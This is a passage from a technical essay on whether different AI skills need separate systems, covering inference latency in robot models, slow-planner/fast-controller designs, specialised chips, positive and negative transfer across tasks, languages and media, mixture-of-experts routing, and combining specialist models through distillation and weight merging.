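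The table also leaves out two ways to make the model faster. Developers can split the weights among several chips that read their shares simultaneously, though the chips then have to exchange results. They can also store each weight in less than a byte. DeepSeek-V4 uses half a byte for most of its weights, which would nearly double the speeds in the table. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, close to the example here. Even at half a byte each, the 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 800 gigabytes of memory. A Rubin chip has 288, so a model like this has to run on several chips.

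A chip can also use each weight for many inputs before fetching the next, which increases total output but doesn't produce any single answer sooner. This would help a search program with many positions to evaluate, until arithmetic became the limit. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 110 billion for the large model. A B100 performs up to 1,750 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, enough for about 16,000 tokens a second. Even if the model could judge a chess position from a single token, Stockfish was more than 4,000 times as fast in 2017. A large general model can't match that speed, so it would have to choose very carefully which positions to evaluate or use another program for the search.

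### Planning a block of actions

The robot calculation above assumed that the model writes one number at a time, but most recent robot models work differently. As *VLALagBench* (2026) explains, a vision-language model first processes the camera images and the instruction, then a smaller action network predicts a whole block of future movements. In many of these models, the action network starts from random numbers and refines the whole block together over a few passes.

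π0's blocks contain 50 actions for a two-armed robot. Each action has 14 numbers, so a block has 700. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a version of π0 that wrote these numbers one by one would need 328 milliseconds on a B100. The actual design needs 3.2 milliseconds, because it refines the whole block in ten passes. Making the block five times longer adds only 11% to the total time, since the chip fetches the same weights however many actions they produce.

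Jiang and colleagues also considered a hypothetical version of π0 with 81 billion parameters. It could produce 9.6 blocks a second on one B100, or up to 480 actions a second if the robot carried out every action in each block. That is more than 20 times the rate in the table for a smaller model that generates each number separately.

But while a robot works through a block of predicted actions, it isn't reacting to anything that has happened since the last image it processed. EndoVLA-OOV predicts 20 actions in 70.1 milliseconds, or one every 3.5 milliseconds. If a vessel tears just after the camera takes an image, the system might not start on the next image for 70 milliseconds, and would then need another 70 to respond. The robot could therefore take 140 milliseconds to respond to the tear, even while receiving a command every 3.5 milliseconds. The team sees a possible role for a separate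 controller that would take over near the target, use new images more often and move the tip precisely.

Overlapping the blocks shortens this gap. The system in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) predicts 32 steps but starts calculating a new block after every five. The arm keeps moving during the calculation, so the new block has to begin with the steps the arm will have taken by the time the block is ready. The system holds those steps fixed, lets the following ones change gradually more and leaves the last ones free. In *CT-VAM* (2026), the calculation finishes while the arm is still moving, at least on a desktop graphics processor, so the arm receives its full 20 commands a second without pausing.

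Developers can also train a model to handle delay. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a general robot model with simulated delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. This teaches the model to continue smoothly from movements already under way, although it can't give the model information about what happened during the delay. Such a delay rarely matters when a robot is folding a shirt, but it could matter a great deal during surgery near an artery.

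### A slow planner and a fast controller

A robot can react faster if its large network doesn't have to run every time. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, built its Helix system from two networks. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second and summarises them in a list of numbers. A controller with 80 million parameters combines the latest summary with new camera images and sets the robot's joints 200 times a second. At two bytes per parameter, Jetson Thor could read the controller's weights in 0.6 milliseconds.

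NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has a similar pair of networks, which run about 10 and 120 times a second. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics keeps its large network in a data centre and a small one on the robot.

The two parts of such a system run at different speeds but can be trained together. Figure trained both parts of Helix jointly, so errors in the robot's movements were also used to adjust the large network's weights. NVIDIA also trained the two parts of GR00T N1 together. Each of these systems combines parts with different memory and computing needs.

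π0.7 is a more mixed case. Its main model has a vision-language part with 4 billion parameters and an action network with 860 million. Ai and colleagues trained them side by side but didn't let errors in the action network change the larger part. While the robot works, a second model can supply the next instruction, such as "open the fridge door", and a third can draw a picture of what the scene should soon look like. They run separately from the main model, which simply uses their latest output. The pictures can be up to four seconds old before the system requests a new one, and the model that draws them started out as a 14-billion-parameter image generator. With all these parts switched on, π0.7 is one product but several sets of weights.

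The time saved by dividing a system this way depends on how much data must pass between the parts. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's large network on a server and its action network on the robot. The action network needs all of the large network's stored intermediate results, which take 258 milliseconds to download over a 5G connection. The robot would do better to run both networks on its own chip, even though that chip is slower. Helix's short summary would be much quicker to send.

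The system in *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) runs its large model least often, only once at the start of each task. Its latency is less than a fifth of OpenVLA's. One run is enough because the instruction and the goal stay the same throughout the task. In surgery, unexpected bleeding would change the goal, and the fast controller would need the large model again.

### One model at several sizes and speeds

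If even part of a large model is too slow, its developers can train a smaller one to reproduce its outputs, which is called distillation. Google distilled the large network in Gemini Robotics and, with other improvements, cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. A model with 3 billion active parameters would run each step about 18 times faster than the model with 55 billion. Robot models can be much smaller still. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory and produces 32 blocks a second on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time to transfer images to the card.

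Distillation partly supports the resource argument. The smaller model has its own weights, and it is a specialist if its developers distil only what a surgical robot needs. But its skill comes from a general model, as a fine-tuned copy's does, so it isn't evidence that surgical skill has to develop separately.

A nested model avoids the second set of weights by containing a small model inside a large one. Developers can put the thousands of units in each transformer layer in a fixed order and let the small version use only some of them, such as the first half. Training adjusts the shared weights to reduce the errors of both versions. Google's Gemma 3n, which runs on phones and laptops, includes a complete smaller model of this kind. A robot could use the small version while moving and the full version while planning, although the small version would still have only a small model's capacity.

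Developers can also vary how long a model reasons before it answers, without changing its size. Each DeepSeek-V4 model has several levels of reasoning effort that use the same weights. With more time to reason, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on reasoning tests but remained behind on knowledge tests. More time helps when a problem needs more steps, but not when the model never stored a fact the answer depends on.

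This flexibility suits strategy, where a planner may have hours, but reasoning in words is slow for a control loop. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a language model keeps rewording the instructions it gives to a robot model. The robot succeeds more often, but the combined system can replan only once every 278 milliseconds, mostly because writing the instructions takes so long. Each plan covers five movements, which last 250 milliseconds in total. The team measured this in simulation, where the robot can wait. A real arm would run out of movements slightly before each new plan arrived, even if the system started every calculation as early as possible.

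### Specialised chips

Some machines can do only one job well. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designs supercomputers called Anton for molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of every atom in, say, a protein surrounded by water. Each step of the simulation covers about 2.5 femtoseconds, or 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes about 400 billion steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. The simulation would take almost 13 years if each step took a millisecond to compute, but less than five days if each took a microsecond.

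Anton therefore has circuits dedicated to calculating the forces between pairs of atoms. Each chip handles one region of the simulated space and exchanges data mainly with its neighbours. This design is very poorly suited to running a language model. But Anton uses physical equations that people wrote down, so it doesn't need to learn them. Anton is a good argument for building a specialised machine, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI system that learns to simulate physics has to be separate from one that learns to perform surgery.

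Chips for neural networks are specialised for the low-precision arithmetic that these networks tolerate. NVIDIA's Rubin can do 35 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers in training, about a thousand times more than the 33 trillion it can do on the 64-bit numbers that many conventional physics programs use. This gives learned simulators such as GraphCast an advantage over programs that solve physical equations, and lets them share hardware with language models.

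Some newer chips only run models that have already been trained. One is NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, which entered full production in August 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*. NVIDIA designed it to reduce latency. Groq's design keeps the weights in memory on the chip, which is much faster to read than off-chip memory but holds far less, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

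These specialised chips run general-purpose models. NVIDIA advertises combined Groq and Rubin racks for models with a trillion parameters and contexts of a million tokens, and projects up to 35 times as much output for the same power. Narrow specialist systems rarely need anything so large. Chip makers also have a strong reason to design for the most widely used architecture, currently the transformer. Specialist systems built as transformers benefit too, but the best hardware may suit those with unusual architectures less well than it suits their general-purpose rivals.

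### When a deadline would require a separate system

None of these techniques removes the deadline. In one millisecond, a B100 can read 8 gigabytes of weights and a Jetson Thor can read 0.27 gigabytes, so a network that has to run from start to finish in that time can't use more weights than that.

This limits how many weights the network can use at once, not how many it can store. Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, more than 400 times what it can read in a millisecond. A mixture of experts could store weights for surgery, laundry and cooking there and read only the ones it needed. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model already uses only about 3% of its weights for each token. It selects weights again for each token, but a robot could keep using the same ones for a whole operation.

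A surgical controller, a strategist and a weather simulator have to run in different ways because they need different resources. The controller needs a small active network near the patient, the strategist needs time, and the simulator needs an input format that packs many numbers together. All three can still be parts of one system that were trained together and share much of what they learned. The controller's need to respond quickly would require training it separately only if training it with the other parts made it worse at its job.

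## Do skills help or hurt one another when one network learns them all?

Training a surgical controller together with a strategist and a simulator could make it better at surgery, make it worse, or have no effect. Learning one task can help with another, which is called positive transfer, or harm it, which is called negative transfer. The same training can do both, as when learning from text makes some networks better at describing pictures but worse at producing them.

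### Two tasks and one weight

The simplest example of negative transfer is a network with a single weight, w, whose output is w whatever the input. Task A requires an output of 1 and task B requires −1. If training penalises squared errors, the total loss is

(w − 1)² + (w + 1)² = 2w² + 2,

which is lowest when w = 0. The network is then wrong by 1 on both tasks, although a one-weight specialist could do either of them perfectly.

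Training stops at w = 0 because the two tasks have conflicting gradients. A gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. At w = 0 the slope is −2 for task A and +2 for task B, so A's examples push the weight up as hard as B's push it down.

Now suppose that the input includes a label, t, which is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and that the network has a second weight, v, so its output is w + vt. With w = 0 and v = 1, it gives the right answer for both tasks, 1 for A and −1 for B. Training can find this solution easily. If both weights start at 0, the slope of each task's loss with respect to v is −2, so training on either task increases v.

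Without the label, no number of extra weights would help, because the network would still have to give A and B the same answer. Even with the label, adding tasks can require more weights. Suppose that task C has the label 0 and requires an output of 5. The output for C is w, so w would have to be 5, but A and B need it to be 0. The network would need a third weight. If C required an output of 0 instead, the existing weights would already solve it. An extra task therefore needs no extra weights when its solution fits a pattern that the network has already learned.

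Large networks can often recognise a task from its input, since a protein sequence looks nothing like a question about contract law. Labelling the task can still help when tasks look alike. He, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Biology-Instructions*, trained a language model on 21 biology tasks and found that it had trouble telling them apart, so they put the task's name in front of 30% of the training questions. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-S1-Pro*, describe a Chinese model for both scientific and general use. They gave scientific and general training examples different opening instructions to reduce conflicts between the two.

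### Many languages in one model

Languages are a good test of transfer because each is a separate skill but many share words, grammar or an alphabet. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues described a "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured whether learning one language helps or hurts another in 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of, say, Portuguese. They then trained a second model on equal parts Portuguese and Spanish, and counted the total tokens it needed to match the first model's Portuguese. If it needed 84 billion, it had seen as much Portuguese as the first model, so the Spanish had made no difference. A lower number would mean that Spanish had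 helped, and a higher number that it had hurt.

Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. But on average, pairs of languages interfered with each other, even when both used the same script. On a scale where 0 means no effect, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. The effect often ran in only one direction. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much help it got in return.

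For models with many languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = minimum + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text per language, and the other letters are constants. The middle term is the loss from limited capacity, and it grows as languages are added. The last term is the loss from limited data, and it shrinks, because each language benefits a little from the others. With four times as many languages, the capacity term rises by about 16% and the data term falls by about 5%.

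A developer can cancel out the harm by making the model 1.4 times as large and training it on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text for each language. Training then takes about 3.8 times as much computing power. Building four models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the computing power and four times as many weights. The single model therefore takes slightly less computing power to train and has far fewer weights than the four together, but each use takes about 40% more computing power than using one of the four, assuming that it uses all its weights every time. This is a smaller version of the saving from shared learning in the earlier argument about finite resources.

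Longpre and colleagues also compared two ways to build a 2-billion-parameter model for a single language. Fine-tuning a multilingual model gave better results at first, but a model trained only on the target language caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and then did better. Even 144 billion tokens is roughly the text of a million books, and few specialised fields have close to that much.

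### Text, images and sound

Different media have less in common than different languages do, so more conflict seems likely. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and computer code. They say that two kinds of data compete if a single model does worse on them than two separate models trained on the same amounts. Their formula for the loss on an equal mixture is

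average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms are the competition between them. Competition shrinks as the model (N) and the data (D) grow, while C stays the same. So if C is greater than zero, the two skills will start to help each other once the model and the data are large enough. The formula predicted that speech and text would reach this point at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team trained a model of that size, and it beat separate models for speech and text.

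Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more lasting interference in 268 experiments with text, images and sound. In their formula, training on another medium changes how much each token of data is worth, by a factor of

exp(v × h),

where h is the other medium's share of the training data and v is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Images harmed sound the most, with v = −0.795. In a mixture of half images and half sound, each token of sound is therefore worth only about two-thirds as much as it would be alone. In a mixture of half images and half text, each token of text is worth about three-quarters as much. Sound made almost no difference to text or images.

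Whether text helps or harms a model's work with images depends on the task. Text helped with describing images (v = 0.40) and harmed generating them (v = −0.72). In an equal mixture, this makes the image data worth 22% more for describing and 30% less for generating. Before the team separated the two tasks, text seemed to harm images about as much as images harmed text.

Training on several media also leaves less capacity for each. Under the formula, when sound makes up a tenth of the training data, the model effectively has only 19% of its parameters available for sound. The figure for text, when it makes up a tenth of the data, is 66%. A model about five times as large would make up for the loss in sound, and the loss generally shrinks as models grow.

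The two formulas lead to different expectations about very large models. Khandelwal and colleagues' formula has no equivalent of the constant C, so in it a larger model can weaken interference but never turn it into help. Their results don't contradict the earlier ones, because they fitted the formula to models with at most 8.3 billion parameters, and speech and text stopped competing at 30 billion. They also warn that the numbers probably depend on how a model converts images and sound into tokens.

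Some skills require combining two kinds of data. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained a network on pictures of four digits and recordings of four spoken digits. The network had to give four answers. One depended only on the picture, one depended only on the recording, and one could be found in either. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a written digit and a spoken digit, so neither the picture nor the recording was any use alone.

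Separate pictures and recordings helped the network with the first three answers, but it learned the sum only from matched pairs. It made no progress on the sum until it had seen about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs counting repeats. When all the pairs came at the start of training, the network learned the sum and then forgot it while training on unmatched examples.

This limits what a general model can gain from the breadth of its training. A surgeon, for example, has to relate what the camera shows to the force on an instrument. If the results for digits carry over, a model could train on any number of surgical videos, and on any number of force measurements from other operations, without learning that relation. Both a general model and a specialist would need video and force recordings from the same operation.

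### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces some of those weights with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses between them. Zou and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers.
2. The router multiplies this list by its own weights to get a score for each expert, and converts the scores into probabilities.
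3. It keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities and rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Only the chosen experts process the token. The layer adds their outputs together, weighted by the rescaled probabilities.

If the two best experts have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, for example, their weights in the final sum are two-thirds and one-third. The next layer has its own experts and its own router to choose among them. For each token, Intern-S1-Pro uses eight experts per layer and 22 billion of its trillion parameters.

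Routing can reduce conflicts between tasks. A training example changes only the weights of the experts that process it, so if proteins and contracts go to different experts, training on one doesn't change the experts used for the other. The router works like the label in the two-weight example, except that the network has to learn the labels itself because nobody assigns subjects to experts.

Models differ in how much their experts specialise by subject. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts five models used for questions about medicine, law, mathematics, programming and other subjects. They gave each subject an isolation score, which is 0 if it uses the same experts as the other subjects in the same proportions, and 1 if it shares none with them. For medicine, Qwen3-235B scored 0.58, GLM-4.6 scored 0.39 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. The highest score overall was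 0.64, for law in a smaller Qwen model.

Systems with no weights in common would score 1, and all five models score well below that. Khandelwal and colleagues found even less division in their own models, where text, images and sound had no separate experts. They suspect the three compete for capacity because they share experts.

Mixtures of experts give some support to Goldfeder and colleagues' view that a general network needs specialised parts. Developers adopted them partly to limit interference between skills, and the models use a somewhat different set of experts for medicine and law than for other subjects. But the experts aren't specialists in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, used largely the same experts for medicine as for everything else, which suggests that a general network doesn't need to divide its work by subject.

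The routing records don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. Two subjects could use the same expert for different purposes, and an expert that a subject rarely uses could still be vital to it. A better test would be to switch off the experts that medical questions use most and see whether only the medical answers get worse.

### A generalist against a biology specialist

Zou and colleagues argue that general training can make a model better at specialised work. They compared Intern-S1-Pro with ChatMultiOmics, the biology model that He and colleagues made by further training an 8-billion-parameter general language model. Both were trained on the same underlying biological data, though Zou and colleagues had rewritten it in more fluent language. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of the 21 tasks.

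The biggest gap was in predicting how brightly mutants of a fluorescent protein glow. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and ChatMultiOmics scored 2.57, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking of the mutants and 0 is no better than chance.

But the models also differ in size and training method. Intern-S1-Pro has 125 times as many total parameters and almost three times as many active ones. To save time, He and colleagues adjusted most of their model's layers only through small sets of added weights until a short final stage. Isolating the effect of general training would require training a model as large as Intern-S1-Pro on biology alone. Reed and colleagues made that kind of comparison with Gato, and their Atari-only model beat the general one of the same size.

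A score of 2.57 also means that ChatMultiOmics had learned almost nothing about the task, so beating it was easy. He and colleagues list the best published result for each task from networks built specially for it, and these are much stronger competitors:

| Task | ChatMultiOmics | Intern-S1-Pro | Purpose-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a fluorescent protein | 2.57 | 78.14 | 69.00 |
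| How well an RNA molecule silences a gene | 56.31 | 62.05 | 49.38 |
| What reaction an enzyme speeds up | 19.79 | 72.70 | 88.90 |
| Whether an RNA molecule and a protein interact | 74.26 | 58.51 | 93.20 |
| Family of an RNA molecule | 63.09 | 34.50 | 85.73 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 | about 70 |

The purpose-built networks beat Intern-S1-Pro on 18 of the 21 tasks. On fluorescence, Intern-S1-Pro's lead shrinks from 76 points over the fine-tuned language model to 9 over the purpose-built network, which is small and simple. So the generalist beat a fine-tuned language model but usually lost to systems with their own architecture and data.

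Better evidence for positive transfer comes from the smaller model, because He and colleagues changed its training without changing its size. When they trained it only on biological questions and answers, it stayed close to chance on most tasks. The same questions and answers improved it far more after it had been trained to predict unlabelled sequences of DNA, RNA and protein. Its score for identifying the family of an RNA molecule rose from 0 to 62.77, and its score for interactions between RNA and proteins rose from 1.61 to 70.80. Its fluorescence score hardly improved. These tasks are closely related, so transfer between them is easier to achieve than transfer from contract law to proteins, for example.

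### Removing one subject from training

Another way to look for transfer is to leave one subject out of training and see how much skill in that subject remains. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%.

Much of the skill would then have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from general programming and problem-solving. An attacker has to understand how a program works and notice what its author overlooked, and a model can learn to do both by writing and repairing ordinary software. But some useful material might have got past the filter, since manuals and bug reports can describe weaknesses without mentioning attacks.

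In this example, leaving out the specialised material would double the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. That is a good reason to include it when building the best possible hacking system. But leaving it out would do little to keep a dangerous skill out of a general model, which would still pass 80% of the test.

### Do all abilities rise together?

If skills help one another, a model that is good at one thing should tend to be good at others. Test scores often do follow this pattern. Zou and colleagues compared five models from late 2025 and early 2026 on a range of tests, including these four:

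| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Questions about images | Finding items on a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 92.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 77.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 86.9 | 81.0 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 79.5 | 49.4 |

The first three tests rank the models in nearly the same order. Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a common factor. They first put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its spread. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which measures how closely the two agree on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.92 for mathematics and programming, 0.89 for mathematics and images, and 0.98 for programming and images. The common factor is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that captures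 as much of the difference between models as possible. For these three tests, it captures about 95%.

Including the fourth test changes the result. GPT-5.2 is the best of the five models at mathematics and by far the worst at finding items on a screen, perhaps because of the test's instructions for giving the answer. The common factor of all four tests still accounts for about 80% of the differences, but the screen test has a negative weight, so a lower score on it raises a model's estimated capability. Five models are too few for serious statistics, and a single odd score causes this reversal. A larger sample would make the factor more stable, but it would still depend on which tests were included.

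A common factor is also weak evidence of transfer, because developers with more computing power and better data usually use them to improve everything at once. Scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Training aimed at one field can also keep scores from rising together. On SciReasoner, a broad test of scientific tasks, Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.7, although Gemini was better at mathematics, programming and questions about images.

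Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more basic objection to a single scale. They call AI's uneven abilities "strange intelligence" because the pattern differs from the human one. In people, skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go along with some wider abilities, but a machine that solves the same puzzles may have none of those abilities. They conclude that an absurd mistake doesn't prove a system is generally weak, and that an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't justify trusting it with another.

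The objection can hold even if written exams share a strong common factor. A model that scores higher in mathematics and programming will probably do better on the next written exam too. But none of these tests measures anything like guiding an instrument through tissue, so a hospital would have to test that skill directly.

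## Can separately trained specialists be combined into one network?

Developers can avoid some of the conflicts of joint training by training a specialist for each skill and then combining the specialists. Several developers of large language models now do this. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that learned from more than ten specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that learned from twelve, including specialists in coding and office work. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for a model that creates and edits images, because training on all the tasks together had improved some at the expense of others.

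If specialists can be combined with little loss in performance, one network can match several of them even when nobody knows how to train it well on all their tasks at once.

### Why train specialists first?

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that different skills need different kinds of reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a software agent has to run its code in a test environment, and creative writing needs a grader with a list of criteria. If each skill is trained separately, several teams can work at the same time, and a failed run for one skill doesn't force the others to start again.

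Developers could also train one model on each skill in turn, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that an earlier skill depends on. Ma and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, then to do mathematics, then to fix software. Its mathematics scores fell during the software stage, and it ended with only 57% of the improvement that a mathematics specialist had made. But it kept 98% of the improvement in following instructions, which it had learned first.

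Training on all three skills together achieved an average of 88% of the specialists' improvements, and combining three specialists achieved 94%. The combining stage needed about 25,000 examples to bring instruction-following up to the specialist's level, while joint training needed at least 150,000 to come close. But the specialists had already used 150,000 to 175,000 examples each, so the whole process didn't use fewer examples than joint training.

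### How DeepSeek combines its specialists

The December 2025 report *DeepSeek-V3.2* described a simple way to combine specialists. DeepSeek trained separate models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work (multi-step tasks that involve tools). These specialists then wrote training examples for the final model, much as specialist agents had supplied the recordings that Gato copied. DeepSeek found that models trained on these examples performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively eliminated the difference. This reinforcement learning covered reasoning, agent work and human preferences together, to avoid the forgetting that comes with training in separate stages.

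For V4, DeepSeek replaced the joint reinforcement learning with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the model learns from its own answers instead of copying someone else's. The procedure has five steps:

1. DeepSeek trains a base model on at least 32 trillion tokens.
2. It trains a separate expert from this base for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work. Each expert learns first from good examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards designed for its field.
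3. A further model, called the student, receives a question and writes its own answer.
4. The expert for that field, now called the teacher, processes the student's answer. At every position, it calculates a probability for each token that could have come next.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay the same.

The training minimises the sum

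loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i),

where wᵢ is the importance that DeepSeek gives to teacher i. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At a single position in the answer,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v, p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. The result is zero only if the two agree completely. This version is called the reverse KL because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the forward KL weights it by the teacher's.

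Suppose the teacher gives two words a probability of just under 50% each. A student that always picks the same one has a reverse KL loss of about 0.69, while a student that always picks a word with a teacher probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. Training with the reverse KL therefore steers the student towards words that the teacher considers likely. The penalty for using only some of the teacher's good options is much smaller, which suits mathematics because one correct method is enough.

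Learning from its own answers prepares the student for its own mistakes. A student that only copies the teacher's answers gets little practice at continuing after an error the teacher would never make. The teacher's feedback is also much more detailed than the usual reward in reinforcement learning, which may be a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long.

### Six specialists in one model

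Liang, Qu and colleagues published the most detailed test, *Branch and Consolidate*, in November 2026. They trained Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, further to get a shared student. They then made six specialists from that student by large-scale fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and combined the specialists into one model of the same size.

| Skill | Student | Specialist | Combined model |
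|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 |
| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 73.57 |

Liang and colleagues summarise the result as a recovery rate, the share of the specialists' average gain that the combined model keeps:

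recovery = (combined − student) / (specialists − student) = (73.57 − 70.10) / (73.67 − 70.10) = 3.47 / 3.57 ≈ 97%.

The combined model beat its perception teacher by 1.27 points and fell short of the other five teachers by 0.13 to 0.77 points, with the largest gap in domain reasoning. The perception gain partly offsets these gaps in the average. Excluding perception, the recovery rate is 90%.

Even 90% is impressive for a model with 35 billion parameters, the same size as each of its six teachers, which have 210 billion in total. Goldfeder and colleagues expect systems to do better when they concentrate on one task, and here that did help during training. But the skills could then be combined in one network with little loss in performance, so needing specialised training doesn't imply needing separate systems.

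The result depended heavily on the method. All of these methods used the same specialists:

| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging (TIES) | 42.3% |
| Open-MOPD | 69.2% |
| Strongest earlier distillation method (IM-MOPD) | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues, before refinement | 91.3% |
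| Liang and colleagues, after refinement | 97.0% |

Weight merging combines the specialists' weights (the numbers inside each network) without further training. The simplest version averages each weight across the models. TIES keeps only the largest fifth of each specialist's changes and resolves cases where changes to the same weight go in opposite directions. *Open-MOPD* (2026), first tested on three specialists, is a distillation method meant to stop some skills from crowding out others.

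Liang and colleagues combined merging with distillation. They started from the average of the student and all six specialists, then distilled on questions that a specialist had answered correctly but the original student had not. They gave every specialist equal weight. Weighting every token equally instead would have let skills with long answers dominate, since general reasoning took about 5,500 tokens per answer and perception 1,100. That change alone would have cut recovery from 91% to 61%.

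They also guarded against forgetting by using a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher on questions that the original student could already answer. Without this teacher, recovery again fell to 61%.

A short refinement stage then targeted general reasoning, the one skill that still lagged far behind. The team averaged the model with the general-reasoning specialist and distilled for ten more steps. General reasoning rose from 76.76 to 78.90, but business understanding and domain reasoning each lost almost a point, so some conflict between skills remained.

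The team ran the rival methods itself. In a second experiment with public data, a 4-billion-parameter model learned from specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and following instructions. The new method recovered 97.5% of the specialists' average gain and IM-MOPD recovered 94.1%, a much smaller lead than in the first experiment.

### Why averaging fails when specialists drift apart

Two networks can do the same job with different weights, and a network with the average of those weights may do it badly. For example, suppose a tiny network's output is the product of its two weights and should be 1. If one specialist has the weights 1.1 and 0.91 and another has 0.91 and 1.1, averaging their weights gives a network that outputs about 1.01, which is nearly right. If long separate training instead leaves one with 4 and 0.25 and the other with 0.25 and 4, each still outputs exactly 1, but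 the averaged network outputs about 4.5.

Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They moved the student's weights gradually towards each specialist's and measured the score along the way. Business understanding improved early, and simple averaging recovered 74% of that specialist's gain. General reasoning and business tasks that use tools improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's, and the averaged model did worse than the student on both.

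To measure how far a specialist has drifted in its behaviour, the team compared its predictions with the student's at each position in the student's answers. They listed the 32 tokens that each model considered most likely and calculated

overlap = number of tokens on both lists / 32.

If the lists share 24 tokens, for example, the overlap is 75%. The perception specialist had the highest overlap with the student, at 85.5%, and the general-reasoning specialist had the lowest, at 68.8%. The specialist in business tasks with tools was second lowest, so averaging failed on the two skills with the least overlap. But overlap doesn't fully explain the results, because averaging recovered much more of the gain in business understanding than in perception, where the overlap was higher.

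Low overlap also makes distillation harder. The reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token that the student is very unlikely to produce has hardly any effect on training, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Training mostly steers the student away from its current poor choices and does little to steer it towards better ones. Averaging the weights first raised the overlap for general reasoning to 75.3%. Without this step, the overall recovery rate before refinement was 71% instead of 91%.

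This probably explains why basic distillation worked so well for Ma and colleagues and so badly here. Their specialists had learned by reinforcement learning alone, which tends to keep a model close to its starting point. With their original mathematics specialist as the teacher, the student's score on a 2026 mathematics competition rose from 54.5% to 65.3%. When they used a larger and stronger teacher that had been trained separately, the score fell from 54.5% to 51.6%. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4%.

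However, overlap can be a misleading target. When Liang and colleagues trained on random questions instead of selected ones, overlap rose but recovery fell by 14 points, because the student and the specialists already agreed on most of the random questions.

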